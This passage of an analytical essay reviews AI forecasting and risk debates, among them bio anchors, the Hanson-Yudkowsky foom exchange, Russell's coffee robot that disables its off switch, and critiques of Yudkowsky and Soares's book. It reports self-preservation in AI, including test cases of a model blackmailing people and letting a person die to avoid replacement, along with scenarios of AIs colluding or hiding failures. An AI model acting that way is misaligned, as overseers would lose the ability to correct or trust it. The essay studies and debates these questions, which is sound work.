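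| Evolution | What all animal brains computed on the way to humans | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

She then gave each anchor a weight and combined them. The highest guess is ten trillion times the lowest, and nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms. Alexander later pointed out that the extremes roughly cancel, so the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

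### What Yudkowsky wrote for his opponents

Yudkowsky plays himself in the dialogue. His first opponent is Hans Moravec, the roboticist who published *Mind Children* in 1988. The invented Moravec estimates that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, expects supercomputers to match it by about 2010 and concludes that strong AI will arrive around then. Real supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI had not been built.

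Yudkowsky tells him that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. People can plot computing power on a graph, but they have no good measure of knowledge. They also know almost nothing about how the requirement falls as knowledge grows, and plotting computing power more carefully can't make up for these gaps.

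A character called Somebody then counts the operations that evolution used and gets 10⁴³. Yudkowsky answers that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that AIs will differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy, so counting a brain's operations is no more helpful than measuring its power use.

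OpenPhil appears in 2020. Before hearing any details, Yudkowsky asks whether its report puts AGI about thirty years away, and OpenPhil admits that its median is 2050. He calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future.

A fourth opponent, Humbali, keeps asking Yudkowsky what happens if he is wrong. Humbali reasons that Yudkowsky's forecast is more concentrated than OpenPhil's, so any doubt about it should move him towards 2050. Yudkowsky replies with an extreme case, a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, the chance of getting it within 1,000 years would be 1 − 2^(−1,000/50,000), or about 1.4%. That forecast is extremely spread out, yet anyone who held it would be almost sure that AGI won't arrive for a millennium. So general doubt gives no reason to prefer a later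 date. When OpenPhil asks whether Yudkowsky thinks it argues like Humbali, he says "Good heavens, no!" and that he had in mind an effective altruist he had met. Karnofsky agreed on this point, writing that someone who expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology would find no argument in the report for changing their mind.

OpenPhil is a far better opponent than Trapaucius. When Yudkowsky complains that its method would have made terrible predictions in the past, it tells him to test his own reasoning the same way. In 1988 he could have told Moravec that engineers would find a design that needed less computing power than a brain, and that AGI would therefore come before 2010. Yudkowsky concedes that this has some weight, and mentions that he once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. When he adds that he is now older and wiser and has fixed all his past mistakes, OpenPhil answers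 with a skeptical "Uh huh."

The OpenPhil character also answers the charge that it ignores new knowledge by saying that its model already halves the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculates that, at this rate, someone using only the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he finds absurd. OpenPhil says its model fits the past very well. When he asks how, the script has "<Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here.>" in place of a reply.

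Yudkowsky leaves a gap where he could have put a weak argument, and few people who invent dialogues would admit to such a gap. He then says he is unconvinced and spends several paragraphs on what his rebuttal would probably be, so readers get an answer to an argument that nobody has made.

Christiano supplied some of the missing argument in the comments. He looked at Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Modern software would have cut the computing power needed to win that contest to about a fiftieth, and modern hardware would have cut the cost to less than a thousandth. By this measure, hardware had improved much more than software. But software looks far more important for matching the programs of 2015, because old programs barely improve with more hardware. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that the main benefit of new algorithms is that they can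 keep using extra computing power after older ones have stopped gaining from it. Yudkowsky was therefore right that nobody can simply scale up the methods of 2006, but this doesn't show that progress is too irregular to forecast.

### Where Karnofsky's answers differed

OpenPhil calls the methods of 2007 "quaint and archaic" and says people have now found the kind of AI that will very probably become AGI. Karnofsky quoted these lines and objected that Cotra had not assumed this. In a section of her report on transformative AI coming from somewhere else, she argued that by the time anyone can afford to train a gigantic neural network, somebody will plausibly have built the AI that way or in a cheaper way. A new kind of AI would then make her forecast too late without undermining its reasoning. She thought people were especially likely to have found an entirely different path by dates as distant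 as 2075.

Yudkowsky had therefore misdescribed the report. His description was closer to Karnofsky's own opinion. Karnofsky pointed out that deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade, and he thought it "off" to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040.

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked the report as a prediction when it was more useful as a limit. If people could build AGI by brute force by around 2050, and might find an easier way sooner, then 2050 is a soft upper bound. But OpenPhil makes this point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and Yudkowsky answers that the brute-force method would probably not work. He suspects that GPT's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist.

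The OpenPhil character objects that Yudkowsky has been insisting 2050 is predictably too late, which would make it an upper bound, but now denies that it is one. Yudkowsky noticed this mistake in his own argument while writing his opponent's lines, and he admits there is "some justice to that, now that I've come to write out this part". He then divides his criticism into two claims. He says we can learn very little from biology about when AGI will arrive, and he thinks for separate reasons that 2050 is too late.

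Karnofsky seems to have missed this. He quoted OpenPhil's question about the bound and Yudkowsky's first answer, and said that as far as he could tell this was the only part of the dialogue on the subject. He didn't mention the next exchange, in which OpenPhil wins the point. He replied that GPT's exact design might not be enough, but that something fairly close to it, with decades of further work, probably would be.

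Cotra recommended reading her model's result as "a rough central estimate", not simply as an upper bound. She agreed that cheaper ways to build AI were a reason to expect it sooner than the model implied, but she thought other problems, such as a shortage of suitable training data, might cause delays. So Yudkowsky was fair to her when he had OpenPhil defend 2050 as a median. Karnofsky's talk of bounds was partly his own interpretation, which he called his best explanation for skeptics.

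The invented OpenPhil and the real Karnofsky also differed over Moravec. OpenPhil calls Moravec's estimate a vast underestimate and suggests that wishful thinking kept him from noticing how much computation training requires. Karnofsky, who expected transformative AI around 2060, thought Moravec had done impressively well. He argued that Moravec's date of 2010 to 2020 was much nearer the truth than the usual opinion in 1988, which was that nothing of the kind was remotely close. He added that Yudkowsky, who expected AGI earlier than he did, should be even more impressed. None of Yudkowsky's invented opponents defends Moravec this way, though the defense undermines the dialogue's portrayal of past forecasters as a series of failures.

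Moravec may not have predicted AGI in 2010. Christiano called Yudkowsky's account uncharitable and probably a misreading. In the passage Christiano found, Moravec expected a computer as powerful as a brain to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec was predicting large effects from AI somewhere between those years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, skimmed *Mind Children* and found a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by about 2038. Karnofsky had apparently accepted the date in the dialogue, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also gives Moravec's date for AGI as 2010. If Christiano and Kokotajlo read the book correctly, Karnofsky could have defended Moravec much more strongly.

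The invented OpenPhil accepts that its report obeys Platt's Law exactly and argues only that this could be a coincidence. Karnofsky disputed the facts. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less. He also doubted that past forecasts followed the law. A commenter fitted a line to the data and agreed that it pointed to more than thirty years. When the commenter dropped every forecast later than 2100, the law held up better, with a median of 25 years. Karnofsky would have accepted the milder complaint that people have been saying "a few decades" for a long time, though he thought this had been a good answer for most of that time.

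Karnofsky also answered the comparison with electricity, which Somebody can only call absurd. He said he would take forecasts based on watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if nobody had a better measure. In his view, computation came close to meeting these conditions and electricity did not. This is a good answer because it gives a reason for choosing computation over electricity, and Yudkowsky's comparison works only if there is no such reason.

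### Objections from other readers

Carl Shulman, who had debated Yudkowsky in September, wrote the most highly rated comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He said that progress in AI has come from computing power, human research and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few, so forecasters should give most attention to computing power. He thought the dialogue conflated the true claim that hardware isn't the only cause of progress with the claim, which he rejected, that it isn't a very important or even dominant one. Shulman's own forecast from hardware was fairly early. He argued that companies were increasing their spending so quickly that they would soon cover much of the distance to any plausible computing requirement, so the next decade or so deserved a large share of the probability.

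Shulman's comment is a problem for Yudkowsky's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", because Shulman used the same trick and got a result close to what Yudkowsky himself expected. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, agreed with Shulman about hardware and the treatment of Moravec, but thought Yudkowsky was right that many of Cotra's anchors had little basis in engineering. He said her model let people enter their own assumptions, but most would just look at the median.

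The first commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that he had missed the main point. The commenter said that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in entirely different ways, and that anyone who draws conclusions about one from the other must first show that they are connected. On this view, Platt's Law and the details of the report hardly matter. Karnofsky answered that the evolution anchor was a minor part of the report and served mainly as an upper limit. He guessed that people could develop intelligence with no more computation than evolution used, however different their methods.

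Both have a point. As Karnofsky said, one process can limit another even if the two are very different, but the limit may be too high to be useful. A commenter calculated that 10⁴³ operations would take about a year on a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer powered by a large share of the Sun's output. People who expect AGI long before anyone builds such a machine learn very little from that anchor. The anchors based on a brain-sized network are low enough to matter, and for those the dispute is again about whether such a network would work.

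### What went wrong with the forecast

By February 2026, when Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment, which compared the model's inputs with newer data from the research group Epoch AI. Crox mainly examined Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, which had moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by accounting for AIs speeding up AI research.

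Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective computation" to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The term covers both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, so a company that doubles both has four times the effective computation. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, which impressed Alexander because it meant they had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Their big mistake was about algorithms, which they expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year but which became 3 times as efficient. As a result, the computation needed for a task halves in under eight months, rather than the 2.6 years their forecast implied. On a logarithmic scale, the mistake about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of their error.

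In a rough calculation, the assumed growth rate changes the forecast by about ten years. The medium-horizon anchor is about 300 billion times GPT-3's training computation. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach it in about 21 years, in 2041, and growth of 10.7 times a year would reach it in about 11, in 2031. Cotra's median was later than both dates, partly because she expected growth to slow down.

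Her estimate for algorithms came mainly from one study, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on recognising images but could not yet test their ideas on an AI that didn't exist. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Even without her adjustment, the study implies that algorithms became only about 1.7 times more efficient each year. Alexander argues that this figure is low because AlexNet's task had become easy and most of the improvements had already been made, whereas algorithms improve much faster at the frontier. Christiano's chess comparison had pointed to the same difficulty in 2021.

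Cotra's error on this number mattered most, but hardly anybody pressed her on it at the time. Neither the invented opponent nor the real one gave it much attention. Karnofsky's reply doesn't discuss it. In the dialogue, OpenPhil brings it up as a defence, and Yudkowsky jokes that he had been wondering which adjustable number had made the answer come out at thirty years. He came closest to the mistake when he said that even a modest innovation would invalidate the calculation if it more than halved the cost in two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, a way of training a model in parts, which he did not expect to succeed. Many large models now use it. But he never proposed a faster rate, because he considered the whole calculation worthless. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist, who questioned the estimate in passing, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who guessed two years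 later that algorithms would improve faster.

Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. Alexander concluded that Cotra's approach had been sound and that one bad estimate had ruined the result. He took this as encouraging for forecasters. Another forecaster who updated Davidson's model also got about 2030, but used both faster growth and a much lower training requirement, 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶.

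Alexander soon published a reason to doubt his conclusion. In *Open Thread 422*, he passed on an objection that was new to him, from a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI methods in 2020 were about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons have little to do with how well machines learned in 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

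If Schneider-Joseph is right, Cotra had no good estimate of how far AI still had to go, so correcting the estimate of its speed is not enough to fix the method. The 2030 date could be partly luck. Yudkowsky had told the invented Moravec much the same thing, that nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge.

### Whether the dialogue made the better forecast

Yudkowsky later described his critique as clearly correct in retrospect and said it had had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. One LessWrong writer agreed, arguing that people should judge forecasts by their accuracy and that Yudkowsky's had been much more accurate than Cotra's. A commenter on that post defended the dialogue format with an old story about a retired engineer who marks the fault in a machine with chalk, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter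 said that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report, but that the kind of knowledge the engineer charged $495 for is hard to put into equations, and that someone who wanted to pass it on might well write a conversation with their younger self.

The story explains why somebody with good judgement might choose a dialogue. But the engineer's customers can see that the machine works again, while people are judging both AGI forecasts by newer forecasts because AGI has not arrived. Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he refused to name a year and said only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Elsewhere he had made an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, though Alexander did not think Yudkowsky meant it entirely seriously.

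The one technical guess in the dialogue has turned out less well. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4, and they are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. Yudkowsky was talking about GPT's exact design, which companies have since changed, so nobody has tested precisely what he described. The LessWrong writer argued that the biggest recent change, letting a model reason for longer before it answers, was the kind of innovation Yudkowsky had in mind. As evidence, the writer noted that GPT-5 took at most about ten times GPT-4's training computation, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thought the change too small to count as a new paradigm. Longer reasoning has helped. But Yudkowsky used his guess to deny that something like GPT could ever provide an upper bound, and on that question Karnofsky's "something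 not too far off" now looks better.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about when AGI would arrive has held up better than his guess about GPT. He argued that it would probably arrive before 2050 because either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would have decades to find better ones. Alexander considered this basically right, although he thought current methods were succeeding and Yudkowsky had emphasized new ones more.

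There was also some truth in the joke about adjustable numbers. A reader of Alexander's review suggested that social pressure may have settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have changed some other input if she had known the true rate of progress. Alexander doubted it, because Cotra had used the only suitable study available. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo recalled that he had gone through her spreadsheet at the time, changed the numbers he disagreed with and got about 2030. The flexibility that let Cotra reach 2052 also helped him reach an earlier date, and he said working with the model had changed his intuitions.

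Karnofsky knew better than Yudkowsky what he and Cotra believed, and most of his corrections were fair, but they did not improve his forecast. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the OpenPhil character defends a median of 2050. The real Karnofsky, explaining why Platt's Law didn't apply to him, gave a median of about 2060. Yudkowsky had the better forecast even though he had misstated his opponents' reasons.

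## Debates with opponents who share fewer assumptions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed with Yudkowsky about what kind of event the arrival of powerful AI would be, whereas Cotra and Karnofsky disagreed with him mainly about dates. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and argued there in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and comments, along with later exchanges.

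They disagreed about what they called "foom", a scenario in which a single AI improves itself within weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence might make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then gave a real case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could speed up their own improvement in this way. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding without dominating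 any industry. Hanson explained this by arguing that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", because an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, and inventing a mouse doesn't change anybody's brain. He explained the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, while an owner who reinvests it gets compound growth. In mathematical terms, feeding the output back in replaces

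*y* = *f*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

In the bond's case, a straight line becomes an exponential curve. Yudkowsky used this kind of equation to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue. He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving one.

Hanson answered that economies are already full of these feedback loops. Dozens of factors speed each other up while others hold them back, and the economy as a whole usually grows at a steady exponential rate. He counted only three big jumps in that rate, which came with humans, farming and industry. Anyone who picks two factors and leaves out diminishing returns can write equations in which growth accelerates to infinity.

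He also tried to quantify foom. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's ability would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, and he thought taking over the world would require about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that he had a different scenario in mind, in which an AI might take some years to reach a critical point and then need a hundredfold to millionfold improvement to develop nanotechnology, which would supply the rest. They discovered this difference only after four weeks of debate.

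### Whose concepts had anyone tested?

Hanson complained more generally that Yudkowsky relied on "unvetted" abstractions. Economists had spent decades testing their concepts on real growth, whereas Yudkowsky had made up his own. Ngo raised a similar objection in 2021 when he demanded advance predictions, but Hanson also offered a rival set of concepts with a record that people could check.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of Socrates drinking hemlock. Someone might predict that Socrates will die because other people have died after drinking it. But someone who knows how hemlock stops nerves from working muscles could predict his death even if nobody had ever drunk it. Yudkowsky thought only the second kind of reasoning could work for AI, because AI had no precedent.

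Yudkowsky also applied Hanson's standard to Hanson's own model. Economists had tested their models on human economies, but Hanson had used one to forecast an economy of machines, which he treated as "little black boxes" that resemble people and cost less. Yudkowsky's model started with computing power growing as *y* = *eᵗ* while humans do the research. He suggested that if the researchers themselves run on the computers, this becomes d*y*/d*t* = *eʸ*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*) and goes to infinity at time *C*. He didn't expect infinity in practice, but he asked why only his model should count as untested when both went far beyond anything observed. Hanson said that specialists in growth were better placed to judge than the blog's readers. They chose as referee a colleague of Hanson's who had already read his paper and liked it.

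Yudkowsky made a good point that Hanson had defended the easier claim. Even if no AI gets far ahead of the others, all of them together could get far ahead of humans and agree to exclude them. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. Yudkowsky thought the AIs would find it trivial to exempt creatures as slow and defenceless as humans from those protections. The exchange ended there, and neither had any evidence about how AIs would treat human institutions.

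In one December post, Yudkowsky also retold a conversation with a man from outside the field who loved neural networks because "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky told him that ignorance can't make a network work better, and that nobody should expect good results from an AI they don't understand. The man comes across as a fool, but researchers have since built today's AI from neural networks they only partly understand, much as he hoped. Yudkowsky's warning about the results is still serious, but he was wrong to look down on the method. In a comment on the post, Hanson made the better objection that some systems are just a mass of details, which people can master only by learning those details. Readers can therefore compare a weak opponent, whose lines Yudkowsky chose, with a strong one who replied to the post himself.

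### How the 2008 forecasts have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review, scores the predictions that people can already check. It rates Yudkowsky as clearly more accurate about Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson admired Cyc and expected AIs to be able to use it well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. The review also favours Yudkowsky, by a smaller margin, for expecting AI before emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains.

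Hanson predicted better than Yudkowsky whether developers could share their work. He expected competing firms to settle on common designs and copy each other's improvements. Yudkowsky expected AIs to differ so much that each one's thoughts would be "written in a different language", which would keep any gains inside one project. Most leading models now use one kind of network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. Developers can also combine two related image models by averaging the numbers inside them.

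The review gives Hanson another win for emphasising computing power over algorithms. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. But judging by the growth figures Crox used to assess Cotra's forecast, the result looks closer to a draw, because better algorithms contributed nearly as much as extra computing power.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds that Hanson did slightly better overall. One commenter thought the review had read predictions into his posts that he wouldn't have accepted. The reviewer also complained that finding clear predictions in 700 pages was painful, so a recorded debate between real people doesn't automatically produce testable claims.

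Hanson had also compared minds to cities, which work well because people get many interdependent details right, and he mocked the idea that a grand theory would suddenly produce a perfect city. As he expected, progress in AI has involved many small improvements. But one general-purpose network now does work that used to need many separate programs, which fits poorly with his hopes for large stores of hand-entered knowledge.

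No AI has gone from obscurity to ruling the world, and several companies have models of similar ability. Hanson expected this, but Yudkowsky's forecast was about an AI that can improve itself without human help, so it remains untested. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. People now know more, but they may have less time to use that knowledge. By early 2026, many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

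### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected the premise that a capable AI would seek power. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, they argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Instrumental convergence is the idea, which Yudkowsky also relies on, that survival and power help with almost any goal.

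Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said it would necessarily press the button. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the person stops the robot with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so even a robot without hatred or ambition does better by pressing whenever *p* is above zero.

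LeCun said that he understood the argument but that it mattered only if people were able to design a superintelligence and stupid enough to give it such an objective. His remedy amounts to adding a penalty *c* for harming the person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot does it only if *p* is greater than *c*. A large enough penalty solves this case. Russell answered that developers can't work out every necessary penalty in advance, and that companies routinely give machines the wrong objective.

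To show that people can correct objectives, LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell used the example against him, asking why Facebook had stopped and answering that it had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and dealt with them. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people would still have time to deal with the bad effects of a much more powerful system.

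The invented skeptics make LeCun's position look simpler than it was. Trapaucius thinks obedience comes naturally to minds, whereas LeCun thought people had to design it. He also thought that good objectives were hard to write and that there would "be mistakes, no doubt". He wanted developers to be able to change an AI's objective quickly and to train part of it through ordinary interaction, as parents do with children. He argued that this would be easier than governing people or companies, because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. He has since said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, though perhaps not in his lifetime.

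Still, he said things that an author might hesitate to give a fictional skeptic. He compared leaving out the safeguards to building cars without brakes, much as Alfonso offers to add steering fins. He also claimed that a machine built only to stop an evil superintelligence would "win every time" with similar computing power, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". Nobody in the thread asked him to defend this. Google's general-purpose Gemini model has since done better at the Mathematical Olympiad than its more specialised AlphaProof. The two didn't have equal computing power, so this isn't a strict test, but it makes "always" look much too strong.

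Zador objected that killing people would rarely be the robot's best plan because they would retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that an AI nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wanted to prevent. Zador had shown that the robot might not need to kill anyone, but people would still have no control over it.

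Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summarised both sides and suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. By the end, LeCun had listed what he thought everyone accepted, including that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build something both impossible to correct and powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio replied that as systems become more powerful, they get better at exploiting a flawed objective, each mistake does more harm and people have less warning. The thread ends there, without an answer from LeCun to the argument that bears most directly on his plan to correct mistakes as they appear.

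*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* says that nobody changed their mind much and that the discussion was too confused to help newcomers. The second complaint seems too harsh. Bengio's summaries show which steps each side accepted, and few readers would have expected LeCun to accept so many.

### Narayanan's speed limit

LeCun had dismissed some of the discussion as premature because no AI in 2019 could act on its own in the real world. By April 2025 companies were selling AI agents, so Ajeya Cotra could ask a skeptic about actual products. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, she talked to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

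Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them inside real organisations. This takes time, and people are reluctant to let a machine practise where mistakes are serious. He thought this explained why research assistants worked better than shopping agents, since a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase. Cotra replied that skills might carry over from cheap training in games, code and simulations. With enough such training, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's long-term work instead of 10 million.

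Unlike Yudkowsky and Christiano, Cotra and Narayanan easily named evidence that would matter to their disagreement. Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect high costs to last. A general assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also change his view a lot. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, but they aren't a good test of his view, because software is unusually easy to check and a programmer can undo most mistakes before they do harm.

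Narayanan also expected AI to spread gradually, whatever happened inside the AI companies. Cotra answered that he was asking when AI would reach every job, including those where cautious doctors and lawyers delay its use. She was asking where the first disaster might happen, and pointed out that criminals don't wait for regulators. She also worried that companies would use AI mostly to speed up their own research, so the public would see little change until very late.

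Cotra pressed Narayanan hardest about smallpox, asking whether he would support a pause in AI development if a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making the virus. Narayanan first said that testing should give earlier warning, and that governments would do better to control the necessary materials. Cotra asked what to do in the meantime if they were unlucky and the first test gave this result. He then agreed that some version of a pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and attackers couldn't simply use freely available models. An author can have a fictional skeptic concede whenever it suits the story, but Narayanan conceded only after Cotra followed up, and he added conditions that she hadn't mentioned.

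Narayanan replied that if people give up the assumption that danger will grow visibly, their argument has the same structure as a demand for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow without warning. Cotra didn't dispute the comparison. She proposed measuring how far AI companies let their own systems make decisions, lead teams and spend money. Narayanan said that seeing heavy reliance of this kind would substantially change his views. Both supported making companies disclose it, though for different reasons.

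Narayanan did not really answer one of Cotra's objections. He hoped that people could build defences against weak AIs and use AI to strengthen them as the threat grew. Cotra said that if the AIs were misaligned, the defending ones might cooperate with the attackers. Narayanan confirmed that he was assuming otherwise and moved on to the need for better measurement.

### An objection to arguing by parable

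In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes much of its case through stories. Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked both the argument and its use of stories in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three men had an obvious interest in the outcome because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they began by saying that critics thought their work would destroy the world. They complained that nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is fiction. The chapter on why AIs would have the wrong goals contains an 800-word dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but by their account almost no research on real models.

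Barnett and colleagues also examined six pieces of evidence from the book's online appendix, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, and several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented such cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are very human, and that models rarely behave this way.

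In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader answered that a superintelligent human could be disastrous too, since people want different things. This is a good reply, because if an AI threatens people to avoid being replaced, it matters little to them whether the AI learned to do this from human writing or worked it out for itself. The cases of such threats also count against LeCun's assumption that sensible developers would prevent this behaviour with safeguards, because Anthropic had trained its model to behave well. But the threats happened in tests, so developers had the chance to make corrections, which LeCun was counting on.

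The essay argues that friendly behaviour should count as evidence by comparing it to a colleague bringing homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be poisoned, but nobody should believe that without a specific reason. This comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove. People trust a colleague's cookies because they know a lot about human beings, and because nobody has spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to produce that behaviour. Millions of harmless conversations are still evidence about AI, though weaker evidence than they would be about a person.

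The essay's technical argument is better. Evolution can influence behaviour only through genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore compare training to raising a child, who will very probably condemn lending at interest if everyone around them does. Yudkowsky had told Scott Alexander that evolution prepared children to learn morality this way, and the essay doesn't explain why a network would be equally prepared.

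Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people will get only one try, because a method that works on a weak AI has to keep working on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone. The essay answers that there are many stages between helpless and all-powerful, and that people will watch and correct AIs as they pass through them. Microsoft, for example, is hard to control but can't conquer the world. OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems. One reader replied that even if people get steadily better at aligning weak models, they will still have only one try with the first AI that could kill everyone. Both claims can be true, but the intermediate stages will help only if AIs in those stages fail in the same ways as stronger ones and don't hide their failures.

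The essay takes its title from the charge that the theory makes no predictions about AI before the catastrophe. Barnett had said this about MIRI before, and one reader replied by comparing the dispute to people watching a dog in a burning room. Those who expect the dog to die will be proved wrong if the fire goes out, as others predict. But they make the same predictions as someone who thinks the fire will grow and somehow spare the dog, so the two theories are equally untestable until the end. Another reader objected that a theory compatible with every possible observation is unfalsifiable, whatever its rivals predict.

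The first reader was right that optimists who expect powerful, independent AI should also make some predictions. The complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares still applies, though, because they cited current models as support for their theory. If blackmail in a test counts as evidence for the theory, continued good behaviour by more capable models should count at least a little against it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued more cautiously that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can be a reason for concern without an experiment. Both points are true, but they support concern much better than they support the near-certainty in the book's title.

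### Which of these objections the invented skeptics raised

Davis's optimist, Simplicia, argues from the behaviour of real models, as Barnett and colleagues do, and makes the same point about training. Trapaucius never uses this kind of evidence, although Yudkowsky created the character two years after Davis published Simplicia's first dialogue.

None of these characters argues that slow adoption will give people time. Yudkowsky knew that adoption can be slow, because he had cited vaccine approvals when arguing to Christiano that the economy might give no warning of powerful AI. Narayanan starts from similar delays and concludes that society will have time to adapt. Yudkowsky's characters would need Cotra's reply about harmful uses to answer this argument, but none of his skeptics gives them a reason to make it.

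Trapaucius complains that nobody could ever prove Klurl's theory wrong. Hanson, and Barnett and colleagues, make the complaint more effectively because they point to evidence people can check, such as the history of economic growth or the record of released models. Narayanan went further and said what would change his own mind. Trapaucius never says what would change his, so his demand for a test is easy to dismiss as an excuse.

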